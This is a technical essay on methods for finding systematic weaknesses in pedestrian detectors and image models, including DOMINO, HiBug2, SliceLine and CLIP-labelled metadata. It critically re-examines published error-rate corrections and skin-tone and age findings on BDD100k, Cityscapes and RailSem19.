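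### Clustering images that have no metadata

A neural network can turn an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that gives the image a position in a many-dimensional space. Images that the network responds to similarly lie close together. If many of the images the model gets wrong lie close together, they may share a property that nobody has labelled.

Three methods use this idea. Spotlight searches the embedding from the last layers of the model under test for regions with many errors. It gives no descriptions, so a person has to look at the images and work out what they have in common. SVM-FD trains a simple classifier on CLIP embeddings to separate the images the model got wrong from those it got right. DOMINO also uses CLIP, and *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, by Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, explains it in three steps.

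DOMINO computes a CLIP embedding for every image. It then clusters the images with a statistical model that uses each image's embedding, its true label and the tested model's prediction. Images tend to share a cluster if they look alike and the tested model fails on them in the same way. CLIP also embeds text in the same space, so DOMINO can compare each cluster with many candidate phrases and output the closest ones as a description.

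Eyuboglu and colleagues tried DOMINO on a network that had to recognise cars in ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures. The network made 155 errors. One of DOMINO's slices contained 15 photographs taken from inside a car, and others contained vintage trucks, racing cars and police vehicles. The pictures in another slice had nothing obvious in common.

To measure how often DOMINO overlooks a weak slice, researchers trained thousands of models designed to fail on a known slice. For example, they selected portraits in which people with glasses usually wore a tie, and trained a network to detect ties. The network correctly recognised 99.1% of the people without a tie, but only 51.9% of those who wore glasses and no tie. DOMINO found this slice, and the ten images it ranked highest all belonged to it.

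Over the whole experiment, DOMINO, the best method tested, still missed more than 60% of the coherent weak slices. So if DOMINO finds nothing on a pedestrian detector, that is weak evidence that the detector has no systematic weakness. Embeddings that combine images and text, like CLIP's, did 15 percentage points better than embeddings from the model under test, the type that Spotlight uses.

Results could be worse on street scenes than on portraits. *AttributionScanner* (2024), which presents a method that doesn't use an image-text model, warns that DOMINO's slices become less meaningful if the images differ strongly from those its image-text model was trained on. A crop of a pedestrian from a driving scene may be only a few dozen pixels high, much smaller than most captioned photographs. Embedding the whole scene instead mixes the missed pedestrian with everyone else in the picture.

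### Clusters compared with known weak slices

Gannamaneni and colleagues compared the three clustering methods on CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity portraits. They tested a general image classifier that should have recognised a person in every picture. It failed on 5.6% of them, often labelling the picture "artifact" instead.

CelebA has human-made labels for 40 attributes. The researchers ran SliceLine on nine of them, including gender, age, hat and glasses, and used the resulting weak slices as the reference. Hats appeared in all the leading slices. The top slice was women wearing hats, with 2,947 images and an error rate of 69%.

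They then measured the overlap between each clustering method's top slice and the five highest-ranked reference slices. The overlap is the number of images in both slices divided by the number in at least one, so identical slices score 1.

| Method | Images in top slice | Error rate | Overlap with reference slices | Share of all misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOMINO | 11,726 | 62% | 0.13 to 0.24 | 64% |
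| Spotlight | 4,050 | 92% | 0.31 to 0.32 | 33% |
| SVM-FD | 2,642 | 43% | 0.11 to 0.16 | 24% |

SVM-FD was probably scored on only part of the images, because its figures imply an average error rate of 4.5% instead of 5.6%.

DOMINO's top slice held almost two thirds of all the misses. One property is unlikely to explain so many errors, so the slice is close to a plain list of failures. Its descriptions included "vocalist" and "choreographer", which would give a developer little idea of which pictures to collect. SVM-FD described its slice as people wearing a hat, which was correct but left out the combination with gender that made the error rate so high.

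The low overlaps make the clusters look somewhat worse than they are. DOMINO's slice is four times as large as the slice of women in hats, so the overlap between them could not exceed 0.25 even if DOMINO's slice contained all of these women. The measured overlap of 0.13 means that the two slices share about 1,700 images, more than half of the women in hats. Spotlight's slice contains about as many. Some of this sharing is unavoidable, since any large collection of misses will include many women in hats.

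The comparison is also limited because Gannamaneni and colleagues were testing rivals to their own method, compared only the top slice of each, and used a reference that includes only weaknesses the nine attributes can express. They acknowledge that clustering can find weaknesses nobody has listed. DOMINO's fifth slice, which consisted largely of people playing sports, may be an example. Its error rate of 17.6% was about three times the average, but SliceLine could not have reported the slice because none of the nine attributes describes sport.

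Gannamaneni and colleagues reply that a new weakness is useful only if someone can identify it. But a search over a fixed list of properties can't reveal properties missing from the list. A tester who has to cover the properties named in an operational design domain (ODD) could use SliceLine for those and clustering to look for properties the ODD omits.

### Writing the descriptions first

Other methods have a large model describe every image and then search the descriptions. HiBug, from 2023, uses a GPT model to propose attributes and then groups the images by them. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) extends this approach. Its method was called DebugAgent in an earlier version of the paper.

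HiBug2 shows the language model pairs of images from the dataset and asks it to name the differences. It also asks the model for features that tend to cause errors, such as occlusion. The resulting attributes describe the main object, the background and the whole image. For a picture of a van, HiBug produced tags such as "color: white", while HiBug2 added that the van was fully visible and the background cluttered. The language model then chooses one value per attribute for every image, and a search similar to SliceLine's goes through the combinations. It discards slices with fewer than ten members and slices on which the tested model does better than on the larger slice they belong to. Shortcuts made the search about 115 times as fast as plain enumeration for combinations of three attributes, and 510 times as fast for combinations of four.

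Chen and colleagues applied HiBug2 to cars and pedestrians in KITTI. They counted a combination of three attributes as an error slice if its mean IoU was more than 0.2 below the overall mean. This gave 4,808 error slices for the detector YOLOv8 and between 2,014 and 2,918 for three others. These are too many to review one by one, and many of them must contain largely the same objects.

The worst tenth of the slices overlapped by an average of 86% across the four detectors, compared with 31% across three image classifiers. Chen and colleagues conclude that detectors share weaknesses because some scenes are inherently hard. If so, switching to another detector would not remove such a weakness. But the four detectors were tested on the same images with the same labels, so label errors could also contribute to the overlap. For example, a slice of ten cars that happens to include three badly drawn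 boxes would look weak for all four detectors.

HiBug2 also predicts weak slices that the validation data doesn't contain. One of its methods replaces one tag of a known error slice with the most similar tag of the same attribute. On 20 slices predicted this way for each of the two classes, YOLOv8's performance was 64.6% lower than it was overall. When the language model proposed the slices without any information about the detector, the drop was 18.0%. A test set with few night scenes might therefore still point to a weakness at night, which the tester could then check with new images.

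The language model sometimes assigns wrong tags. Chen and colleagues argue that a few wrong tags hardly change the average of a slice. This holds for a slice of 1,000 objects but not for one of ten, the smallest that HiBug2 accepts. Gannamaneni and colleagues instead estimate how often the tags are wrong and correct the error rates accordingly.

*Demonstration of VCR* (Xu, Dhanani and colleagues, 2024) describes VCR, a method for object detectors that does not need a list of attributes. VCR cuts every image into segments with SAM, a general segmentation model, and groups similar segments across the dataset into "concepts" such as pavement or car. It then builds a table with one row per object, recording which concepts the object's box overlaps, the box's size and shape, and how many other boxes are close to it. Finally, it searches the table for combinations of these properties for which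 the detector performs poorly, such as boxes in crowded spots that overlap three person segments and no car.

VCR describes the surroundings of each object separately, which suits street scenes better than a single embedding for the whole picture. Xu and colleagues demonstrated VCR on 10,000 BDD100k images with two standard detectors. Their paper shows how a user would work with the program but doesn't measure how many real weaknesses it finds.

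In *Leveraging Neurosymbolic AI for Slice Discovery*, Collevati, Eiter and Higuera replace the ranked list with logical rules. They turn each image into a list of facts about its objects, then use a program to search for short rules that fit the images the model got wrong but not the others. The method recovered weak slices they had deliberately created, such as a rare type of bicycle that resembles a more common one. But most of the detailed facts, such as colour and material, came from computer-generated scenes, and real street images rarely have descriptions this complete.

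Chen and colleagues note that the methods are hard to compare fairly because they work so differently, and they call for a standard benchmark. The published figures are based on different datasets, models and definitions of a weak slice, so they do not show which of HiBug2, VCR and SliceLine would find the most weaknesses in the same pedestrian detector.

### Searching segmentation models

Segmentation adds another difficulty because the errors are patches of pixels instead of whole objects. In *Automatic Discovery and Assessment of Interpretable Systematic Errors in Semantic Segmentation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2024) looked for things that two models trained on BDD100k mistake for people or bicycles. Their method doesn't need ground truth.

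One method cut out every patch that the model had labelled "person" and gave it to a second model, a general object detector that accepts class names as text. If this detector found no person, the patch counted as a false alarm. For each false alarm, the program found the three most similar false alarms in CLIP's embedding space and had another model write captions for all four. If the patches and the captions agreed, and the caption didn't describe a person, the program reported a systematic error.

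On BDD100k, both models mistook patches of snow and car parts for people, and metal objects and car parts for bicycles. Some of the image patches showed reflections on car bonnets, which the captions wrongly described as water. Human evaluators agreed with 68 to 95% of the program's decisions on whether an error was systematic, depending on the models and the class.

On ACDC, the evaluators found only random errors. This is surprising, since segmentation models generally do worse at night and in bad weather. The object detector that identified the false alarms was right in only 49 to 75% of cases across the two datasets, and some of its lowest scores were on ACDC, so it may have passed on too few real errors to form a pattern. ACDC is also smaller, so a recurring error would have fewer chances to appear.

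Singh and colleagues studied only false alarms, not missed pedestrians. Snow is a recurring source of errors, but they don't report what share of all snow patches the models mistake for people, so it isn't clear that snow is a weak slice. The models had also trained on most of the BDD100k images in the study, with the correct answers, so they would probably make more errors on new images.

Weng, Petersen and colleagues (2026) adapted slice discovery methods to medical image segmentation in *SEG4SEG*. They tested the methods on four types of failure they had created and on two real cases, and found that the methods can identify systematic errors without manual descriptions. Medical images usually show one organ from a standard angle, so this result doesn't guarantee that the methods will work on street scenes with many pedestrians.

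### Errors in the ground truth

A search for high error rates also finds objects whose labels are wrong. Eyuboglu and colleagues noticed several pictures among the ImageNet network's 155 errors on cars that clearly showed a car but had the label "not a car". The evaluation had counted the network's correct predictions on these pictures as errors.

Even a small share of wrong labels can dominate the result if they have something in common. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 pedestrian boxes in the test set actually mark reflections in shop windows. A good detector reports nobody there, so the evaluation counts 100 misses, a fifth of the total. If the metadata has a tag for reflections, this slice has 1% of the data and an error rate of 100%. SliceLine's score at a = 0.95 is then

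0.95 × 19 − 0.05 × 99 = 13.1,

compared with 0.95 for slice A. The wrong labels go straight to the top of the list. If the same 100 errors were spread evenly over all kinds of pedestrians, they would add about one percentage point to every miss rate and create no weak slice.

It is hard to tell from the usual quality figures how often this happens in driving data. The 96% agreement between Cityscapes annotators is measured per pixel, and road, buildings and sky cover most of an image, so the annotators could have disagreed about several distant pedestrians without changing it much. The imprecise weather tags in BDD100k affect how a slice is described, not its error values.

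Labels can also cause a real weakness. ImageNet's categories overlap, so a picture of a person with a prominent object may carry the object's label. Gannamaneni and colleagues link the errors on people in hats to this overlap. The classifier does fail on these people, but inconsistent labels may have taught it to. The RailSem19 labels for plants between the rails had a similar effect.

Slice discovery methods that rely on the ground truth cannot find people whom both the annotators and the model overlooked. When wrong labels do show up as errors, a tester can catch them by looking at the images in the top slices before reporting those slices. This is feasible for ten slices of 100 images but not for several thousand slices.

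### Weak slices that arise by chance

A search also compares so many slices that some will look weak by accident. At the usual 5% level, a statistical test wrongly reports a difference in one case out of 20. Chung and colleagues calculate that with only eight independent tests, the probability of at least one false alarm is already 1 − 0.95⁸ = 34%. For the 162 slices from nine two-valued attributes, the expected number of false alarms is

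162 × 0.05 = 8.1,

even if the model has no systematic weakness whatsoever. The slices overlap, so the false alarms tend to come in groups. If the model happens to miss a few more occluded men than expected, "occluded", "male" and "occluded men" may all look weak.

A fixed threshold can still flag slices that look weak only by chance. Suppose each of the 162 slices contained 500 pedestrians and had a true miss rate of 5%. The measured rates would typically differ from 5% by about 1 percentage point. If the slices were independent, the highest measured rate would be about 7.6%, slightly above the 7.5% cutoff set by Gannamaneni and colleagues' usual threshold of 1.5 times the average.

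The effect is much stronger with HiBug2's minimum of ten members per slice. If the IoU of single objects has a standard deviation of 0.25, the mean of ten objects has one of about 0.08. About one slice in 175 would then fall more than 0.2 below the average by chance, so a search through 100,000 slices of ten objects would produce nearly 600 such slices. An unknown number of the thousands of error slices on KITTI may have arisen by chance, though many have more than ten members.

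The Bonferroni correction is the simplest. It divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so with 162 tests, each slice is tested at the 0.03% level. If the average miss rate is 5%, a slice of 100 pedestrians then needs 15 misses to count as weak, instead of 10. Slice A passes easily, with 75 misses where chance would produce about 25. When a program tests thousands of slices, the correction becomes so strict that small but real weaknesses fail the test.

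SliceFinder uses a more flexible procedure called alpha-investing, which doesn't require the number of tests to be known in advance. The procedure starts with a budget for false alarms, uses some of it on every test and regains some with every slice that passes. This keeps the expected number of false findings below a chosen share, for example 5%, of the expected number of all findings. But SliceFinder risks its entire remaining budget on each test and starts with large slices, so early failures can leave little or nothing for the small ones. The only safeguard against false findings in SliceLine's score and HiBug2's threshold is a minimum slice size.

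All these calculations assume that errors are independent, but errors in consecutive video frames are not. If one dark coat causes 20 misses in a row, a t-test counts them as 20 separate pieces of evidence and will flag far too many slices as weak, even with a correction for the number of tests.

A tester can avoid much of the difficulty by searching one half of the data and measuring the weakest candidates again on the other half. Ten candidates need only ten tests, and the second measurement is free of the upward bias from picking the worst of many slices. The halves should come from different drives so that the same person doesn't appear in both. But splitting the data halves the size of every slice. In the Cityscapes validation set, a slice with 5% of the people would shrink from about 175 people to fewer than 90.

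## A search on all three datasets, step by step

SliceLine needs a table with one row per pedestrian and one column per property, and none of the three datasets comes with a complete one. Gannamaneni and colleagues use CLIP to fill in the table, correct the error rates for CLIP's mistakes, and then run SliceLine. They call this procedure the Systematic Weakness Detector. Its results depend heavily on how well CLIP labels people in street scenes, which members of the same group had tested two years earlier.

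### How well CLIP describes pedestrians

CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet and places pictures and texts in the same embedding space. To label a pedestrian's age, a tester uses CLIP to compare the cropped picture with captions such as "a photo of a young person" and "a photo of an old person". The tester then converts the similarity scores into shares with the same formula used for a segmentation model's class scores. Scores of 25 and 24 become shares of 73% and 27%, so the label is "young". The shares always add up to 100%, so a pedestrian gets an age and a gender label even when only a rucksack and two legs are visible.

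*Investigating CLIP Performance for Meta-data Generation in AD Datasets* (Gannamaneni, Sadaghiani and colleagues, 2023) compared such labels with the true ones on four sets of images. The researchers used several captions per label, such as "young" and "younger" combined with "person", "man", "woman", "guy" and "lady". They turned the scores into shares before averaging them, which gives more weight to captions that fit the picture well. On the celebrity portraits of CelebA, this raised the accuracy for age from 78% with a single caption per label to 86%. The table shows the accuracy with several captions.

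| Property | CelebA portraits (202,599) | Simulated pedestrians (19,090) | Cityscapes (60) | RailSem19 (63) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 99% | 71% | 92% | 89% |
| Age | 86% | 59% | 65% | 68% |
| Skin colour | 56% | 73% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Shirt colour | Not tested | 45% | 78% | 66% |
| Trouser colour | Not tested | 17% | 48% | 50% |

CLIP seems to do better on real pedestrians than on simulated ones, but the two were graded differently. The simulator supplies the true colour of every shirt. For Cityscapes and RailSem19, two people judged whether CLIP's answer for each crop was plausible, which Gannamaneni and colleagues note is more lenient.

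The real crops were also close to a best case for CLIP. Each showed a single person in a box of at least 25,000 pixels, for example 250 by 100. In Cityscapes, an adult has to be within about 17 metres of the camera to appear that large. Even so, CLIP labelled 33 of the 60 people in Cityscapes "old" when only 12 were.

CLIP often gave trousers the same colour as the shirt, so it apparently responds to the dominant colour in the picture. The researchers suggest as a rule of thumb that CLIP is better at recognising properties people tend to mention in captions. They skipped skin colour on Cityscapes and RailSem19 because the people in their samples varied too little, yet dark skin appears in all five slices that the later search ranked worst on Cityscapes.

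### From images to a table

The later search tested a different model on each dataset. For BDD100k, Gannamaneni and colleagues ran a published Faster R-CNN detector on the 10,000 validation images, which it had not trained on. For Cityscapes, they ran SETR, a published segmentation model, on the 3,475 images in the training and validation sets. For RailSem19, they ran Panoptic-FCN, a panoptic model, on all 8,500 images. An industrial partner had trained this model on a large private collection that included RailSem19, and the researchers had no details of the training.

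The first step was to cut every labelled pedestrian out of the images and pad the crops to a square, so that CLIP would not distort anyone's proportions. Each person then got an error value of 0 or 1, depending on how the IoU between the model's output and the labelled person compared with a threshold. The paper doesn't state the threshold.

They then removed everyone whose box was smaller than a minimum area, which the paper doesn't state either. They give three reasons. Neither CLIP nor a human can tell the age of a person who is a few pixels wide. People who appear small are usually farther away, which makes them less urgent for a car. And size affects detection so strongly that it would dominate the list of weak slices and hide the others.

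The published slice sizes imply that about 2,240 people remained in BDD100k after filtering, 7,470 in Cityscapes and 2,120 in RailSem19. If the BDD100k validation images show as many people per image as the training images, the filter removed roughly four fifths of the people in them. The search therefore shows only how the models handle people who appear fairly large. This limit is defensible for a car in town, but much less so for a fast train, which has to detect people while they are still tiny in the image.

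A larger version of CLIP than the one in the earlier study then labelled each crop for gender, skin colour, age, clothing colour and blur. On RailSem19 it also labelled whether the person was a construction worker, because several images show people working near the track. Each of these properties has two values. Occlusion labels for BDD100k came from the dataset's own tags. The area of the box was another property, divided into ten bands with equal numbers of people.

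SliceLine searched single properties and pairs of properties with its default settings. For BDD100k, six two-valued properties and ten size bands give 22 single-property slices and 180 pairs. On RailSem19, the average error rate was about 64%, so the usual threshold of 1.5 times the average would have been 97%. The researchers therefore lowered the threshold to the average.

### Checking the labels by hand

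To estimate how often CLIP was wrong, Gannamaneni and colleagues checked 60 random crops for each label in each dataset. A label's precision is the share of its crops that CLIP labelled correctly. The table gives the precisions of both labels of each property and, in brackets, their sum minus 1. The correction described below divides by the number in brackets, so it is less reliable when that number is low.

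| Property | BDD100k | Cityscapes | RailSem19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male / female | 94% / 84% (0.78) | 97% / 97% (0.94) | 94% / 85% (0.79) |
| Adult / young | 95% / 69% (0.64) | 99% / 56% (0.55) | 97% / 42% (0.39) |
| White / dark skin | 99% / 82% (0.81) | 95% / 55% (0.50) | 89% / 56% (0.45) |
| Bright / dark clothing | 81% / 76% (0.57) | 85% / 65% (0.50) | 79% / 82% (0.61) |
| Not blurry / blurry | 48% / 71% (0.19) | 95% / 63% (0.58) | 84% / 87% (0.71) |
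| Other / construction worker | Not used | Not used | 97% / 65% (0.62) |

CLIP labels gender well in all three datasets, but it is wrong about 58% of the people it labels "young" in RailSem19 and 45% of those it labels dark-skinned in Cityscapes. In BDD100k, fewer than half of the people it labels "not blurry" are sharp.

With a sample of 60 crops, a precision near one half is uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way. The uncertainties in the published table are captioned as half a standard deviation, but for 60 crops they match a full one, so the precisions are no less certain than the table suggests.

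### Correcting the error rates

Wrong labels usually make a weak slice look less weak. If the model misses dark-skinned people more often, and nearly half of the people in the "dark-skinned" slice don't belong there, the lower error rate for those people reduces the slice's average. The correction uses two equations to remove this effect.

Take sharpness in BDD100k. The tester wants x, the error rate on people who really are sharp, and y, the error rate on those who really are blurry. The data only provide e₁, the error rate on people CLIP labels "not blurry", and e₂, the error rate on people it labels "blurry". If p₁ and p₂ are the precisions of the two labels, each labelled group is a mixture:

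e₁ = p₁x + (1 − p₁)y

e₂ = (1 − p₂)x + p₂y

Multiplying the first equation by p₂ and the second by (1 − p₁), and subtracting, eliminates y and leaves

x = (p₂e₁ − (1 − p₁)e₂) / (p₁ + p₂ − 1).

Suppose the detector misses 7% of the people labelled "not blurry" and 5% of those labelled "blurry". With p₁ = 0.48 and p₂ = 0.71, the corrected error rates are

x = (0.71 × 7% − 0.52 × 5%) / 0.19 = 12.5%

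y = (0.48 × 5% − 0.29 × 7%) / 0.19 = 2%.

The correction turns an observed gap of 2 points into one of more than 10 because the formula divides the observed gap by the denominator, here 0.19. This also magnifies any error in the inputs. If the true precision of "not blurry" is 0.42 instead of 0.48, the corrected rate is about 16%. If it is 0.54, the rate is about 11%. If both precisions are 6 points too high, which is unlikely but possible with 60 crops each, the rate is 24%. When the denominator is close to zero, the labels carry almost no information about the property, and the program discards the slice as invalid.

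The derivation also assumes that the model's error rate on sharp people is the same whether or not CLIP labels them correctly, and likewise for blurry people. Gannamaneni and colleagues call this the independence assumption and report that it does not always hold in their experiments. Their exact formula has two additional terms for these differences in error rate, but measuring them would take a lot of manual work, so the search leaves them out.

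The omission can matter a great deal when the denominator is small. For example, blurry pedestrians may stand behind a parked car that is in sharp focus. CLIP may respond to the car and label the crop "not blurry", while the detector misses the person because of the car. If this makes the error rate on blurry people 3 points higher where CLIP mislabels them than where it labels them correctly, the exact formula gives a true error rate on sharp people of about 6.6% instead of 12.5%, and most of the weakness disappears.

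Results for pairs of properties are even more fragile. Checking 60 crops for every pair would be too much work, so the program treats CLIP's mistakes on two properties as independent and multiplies the precisions. In RailSem19, the label "young" is right 42% of the time and "dark-skinned" 56% of the time, so for people given both labels, the estimated chance that both are right is only 24%. The program also multiplies the denominators, which gives 0.39 × 0.45 = 0.18.

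The program runs SliceLine once on the observed error rates and once on the corrected ones. It then merges the two lists, removes duplicates and invalid slices, and sorts the rest by score.

### Tests with known answers

Gannamaneni and colleagues first tested the procedure on synthetic data with 200,000 rows and nine binary properties, some of them rare. They concentrated errors in chosen slices, and about 30 of the 162 possible slices were weak. They then replaced the true properties with imperfect labels of good, medium or bad quality and ran the search 100 times for each quality level.

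With good labels (more than 80% correct), the search found nearly the same slices with and without the correction. With medium and bad labels, the uncorrected error rates of strong and weak slices became similar, and with bad labels only a few weak slices still stood out. The merged list recovered most of the weak slices but also included some false findings. The corrected error rates were either close to the true rates or too high.

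This test confirms that the algebra works when its assumption holds. The researchers built the data without correlations between properties, and the labelling mistakes were unrelated to the simulated model's errors. Real crops may not meet these conditions, because a dark or half-hidden person is hard for both CLIP and the detector.

CelebA is a harder test because its pictures are real and humans labelled them. The model tested was the image classifier that often fails to recognise people in hats. The table compares the error rates of the seven slices the merged search ranked highest, all of which contain hats.

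| People with hats who are also | Observed with CLIP's labels | After correction | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a beard | 33% | 69% | 51% |
| Not smiling | 36% | 60% | 45% |
| Female | 38% | 61% | 69% |
| Young | 34% | 54% | 50% |
| Without glasses | 33% | 54% | 45% |
| Without a goatee | 33% | 53% | 46% |
| Not bald | 32% | 51% | 44% |

The observed rates are too low in all seven slices. The corrected rates are closer to the truth in five slices, equally far off in one and farther off in one. They are too high in six of the seven. On average, the correction reduces the error from 16 percentage points to 10. A corrected rate can still easily be wrong by 10 points or more, even with portraits, which CLIP labels much better than it labels pedestrians.

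The ranking is more reliable than the rates. The merged list's top seven included the six worst slices according to the human labels. Without correction, the search ranked people with hats and pale skin as the worst slice. CLIP is very poor at recognising pale skin. In the 2023 study, only 7% of the people that the smaller version of CLIP labelled pale were pale according to the human labels. The corrected search rejected this slice as invalid. Among the top 60 slices, the merged search found every truly weak one, along with a number that were not weak.

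Gannamaneni and colleagues argue that overestimating a weakness is safer than missing it. That is reasonable for a first warning, but a developer who can afford to collect new images for only two or three groups may choose the wrong ones because of an inflated error rate.

### The weakest slices in each dataset

The search returned five slices per dataset. The table shows three of the five, including the one ranked first. The sizes appear to be corrected estimates, like those in the CelebA test, and not counts of people with a given label.

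| Dataset and average error rate | Slice | People | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100k, 5.7% | Not blurry, occluded (ranked first) | 319 | 22.1% |
| | Not blurry, dark clothing | 508 | 21.0% |
| | Not blurry | 773 | 12.6% |
| Cityscapes, 1.5% | Adult, dark-skinned (ranked first) | 690 | 10.5% |
| | Dark-skinned, dark clothing | 591 | 9.2% |
| | Dark-skinned | 997 | 5.9% |
| RailSem19, 64.4% | Young (ranked first) | 541 | 86.6% |
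| | Dark-skinned, dark clothing | 405 | 88.2% |
| | Young, dark-skinned | 173 | 100% |

At face value, the Cityscapes model is seven times as likely to fail on a dark-skinned adult as on the average pedestrian, and the railway model fails on every young dark-skinned person. The three averages can't be compared because they come from a detector, a segmentation model and a panoptic model, and the IoU thresholds may differ.

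Some of these numbers can't be right, because they show more misses in a subgroup than in the whole group. In BDD100k, the detector missed 12.6% of the 773 sharp people, or about 98, but 21.0% of the 508 who also wore dark clothing, or about 107. In Cityscapes, the model missed about 59 of the dark-skinned people but 72 of the dark-skinned adults. The likely cause is the shortcut for pairs, which multiplies the denominators. For sharp people in dark clothing, the formula divides by 0.19 × 0.57 = 0.11, which magnifies every inaccuracy about ninefold.

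The paper lists one slice with a 100% error rate but puts it 46.0 points above the average of 64.4%, which would make its error rate 110%. The program apparently calculated this impossible rate and cut it off at 100% for the table. I inferred this from the published figures, and the paper doesn't comment on it. The slice's fifth place on the list fits the 110% figure, which gives a SliceLine score of 0.11. With 100%, the score would be −0.04, and the slice would rank below the dataset as a whole.

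The rates for single properties depend on only one denominator, so they are more trustworthy than those for pairs. The observed rates, which the paper doesn't print, can also be calculated from them. The next table gives the observed rate for the one single-property slice on each list, using the same formula. It also shows how the corrected rate changes if the label's precision is 6 points higher or lower, and how large the observed gap is compared with its standard error, the typical size of a gap that chance would produce.

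| Label | Error rate with this label | Error rate with the opposite label | Corrected rate, with range | Observed gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not blurry (BDD100k) | 7.1% | 5.1% | 12.6% (11% to 16%) | about 2 |
| Dark-skinned (Cityscapes) | 3.6% | 1.1% | 5.9% (5.4% to 6.6%) | about 7 |
| Young (RailSem19) | 69% | 58% | 87% (83% to 92%) | about 5.5 |

### Which findings survive

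The BDD100k result for sharpness is doubtful. The observed rates are about 7% and 5%, and chance could produce a gap of roughly that size, especially in a search through some 200 slices. The sharpness label is also wrong more often than right. The correction enlarges the gap and its uncertainty by the same factor, so it can't make the finding more certain. It would also be odd for a detector to miss sharp people several times as often as blurry ones.

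The role of occlusion in the worst BDD100k slice is more credible. Human annotators supplied the occlusion tags, the detector had not trained on these images, and many other experiments have found the same effect. The absence of "occluded" on its own from the list is not evidence against this. If half of the people are occluded, as with BDD100k's objects overall, their error rate could be at most 11.4% even if they accounted for every miss, which is just too low for fifth place. The 22% figure, though, depends on the doubtful correction for sharpness.

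In Cityscapes, the gap between people labelled dark-skinned and everyone else is too large to be chance, and the exact precision of the label hardly changes it. However, 2,975 of the 3,475 images (86%) are training images, so the average of 1.5% is probably too low for new streets, and the gap could be larger or smaller there.

The researchers used the training images because the validation set is too small. It contains roughly 1,100 of the people in this search, and at an error rate of 1.5% the model would fail on only about 16 of them, too few to divide into slices.

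So the Cityscapes finding holds only in a narrower form, which is that this model fails more often on people whom CLIP labels dark-skinned. According to the hand check, nearly half of these people are not dark-skinned. Gannamaneni and colleagues point out that many Cityscapes scenes are rather grey, and CLIP may be labelling some people by the shade they stand in. The finding doesn't establish whether skin tone itself causes the misses.

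The RailSem19 finding on age is also too large to be chance. But it concerns one model that outsiders can't obtain, tested on images that include some or all of its training data. The average error rate of 64% is strikingly high, given that the people appear fairly large and the model had trained on at least some of the images. The scoring may be part of the reason. RailSem19 has individual outlines for very few people, so in the 2023 study Gannamaneni and colleagues drew a box around each connected patch of person pixels. Two people standing close together then share a box. If the later search did the same, a model that correctly outlined each of them separately would get a low IoU and count as having failed.

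"Young" is also a vague label. In the 2023 study the alternative was "old", and 48 of the 60 people in Cityscapes counted as young. In the later search the alternative was "adult", so "young" suggests children and teenagers, but CLIP assigned it to more than half of the people in RailSem19, and most of those labels were wrong. The result is a good reason to test railway models on children, but it does not show that this model misses children more often than it misses adults. The paper's 100% error rate for young dark-skinned people is unsupported.

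Gannamaneni and colleagues name better labels as the most important improvement and suggest correcting some of them by hand. For the railway set, a tester could judge the age of all 2,120 people by hand. At ten seconds each, this would take about six hours, and the age slice would then need no correction for CLIP's mistakes.

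## Whether skin tone, age or clothing causes missed pedestrians

The automatic search flagged people whom CLIP labelled "dark-skinned" in Cityscapes and "young" in RailSem19, but a high error rate in a group doesn't show that the attribute that defines it causes the errors. Suppose a detector misses 2% of nearby people and 20% of distant ones, whatever they wear. In the test images, 10% of the people in light coats are distant, compared with 40% of those in dark coats. The detector then misses 3.8% of the people in light coats and 9.2% of those in dark coats, although coat colour has no effect. Collecting more pictures of dark coats would do very little to reduce these errors.

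Distance is a confounder in this example because it affects detection and happens to differ between the groups. Testers should hold confounders constant. But size in the image is different, since children look smaller partly because they are shorter. A child 1.1 metres tall at 20 metres appears as tall as a 1.7-metre adult at 31 metres. Comparing these two shows only whether something other than size makes children harder to detect. To learn how much more often a car will miss a child than an adult, a tester has to compare children and adults at the same distance.

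### Skin tone on BDD100k

In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) tested whether detectors detect light-skinned and dark-skinned pedestrians equally well. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six skin types and was designed to predict how easily skin burns in the sun. They counted types 1 to 3 as light and types 4 to 6 as dark.

The researchers first tried to label everyone in BDD100k, but the same annotator sometimes gave the same person different labels on different occasions. They attributed this largely to the tiny crops and kept only people whose bounding boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels. Three paid online workers labelled each person in the training images, and a label counted if at least two of them agreed. The researchers labelled the validation images themselves.

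They then ran eight versions of two standard detectors, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN. All eight had been trained on the everyday photographs in COCO, not on BDD100k, so the BDD100k training images were as new to them as the validation images. The table shows the models' mean average precision, with the score for light-skinned people first.

| Images | People (light / dark) | Precision at IoU 0.5 | Precision at IoU 0.75 |
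|---|---|---|---|
| Validation, everyone | 387 / 100 | 92.0% / 91.4% | 67.1% / 55.9% |
| Validation, without occluded people | Not stated | 94.9% / 94.8% | 74.6% / 62.1% |
| Training, everyone | 2,724 / 789 | 90.7% / 93.2% | 62.0% / 62.2% |
| Training, without occluded people | 1,855 / 570 | 94.6% / 95.1% | 68.6% / 65.1% |

On the validation images, the gap between light-skinned and dark-skinned people is 11 points at the strict IoU threshold and almost zero at the usual one. The detectors therefore found both groups about equally well but placed the boxes less accurately around dark-skinned people. For example, if a person is 157 pixels tall and 64 wide, just above the minimum size, a predicted box of the right size that is 10 pixels too far to one side has an IoU of 54 / 74 = 0.73 and fails the strict test. For an adult of 1.7 metres, those 10 pixels correspond to about 11 centimetres,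 so a car would probably still brake.

Wilson and colleagues then looked for other explanations. Removing occluded people made the gap slightly larger, so occlusion didn't cause it. Darkness is also an unlikely cause, since 15% of the dark-skinned people and 18% of the light-skinned people appeared at night. A detector trained on BDD100k still scored 5.5 points lower on dark-skinned people in daytime images. At night it scored 11.5 points higher on them, but that result is based on 15 people. The control for size was weaker, because the minimum box area excluded people who appeared small in the image, but the remaining people could still differ in size between the groups.

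Another possible cause is that light-skinned people outnumber dark-skinned people by 3.5 to 1 in the training images, so errors on light-skinned people influence training more. When Wilson and colleagues gave errors on dark-skinned people three times the usual weight, scores rose for both groups, but the gap at the strict threshold narrowed only from 6.3 to 5.1 points.

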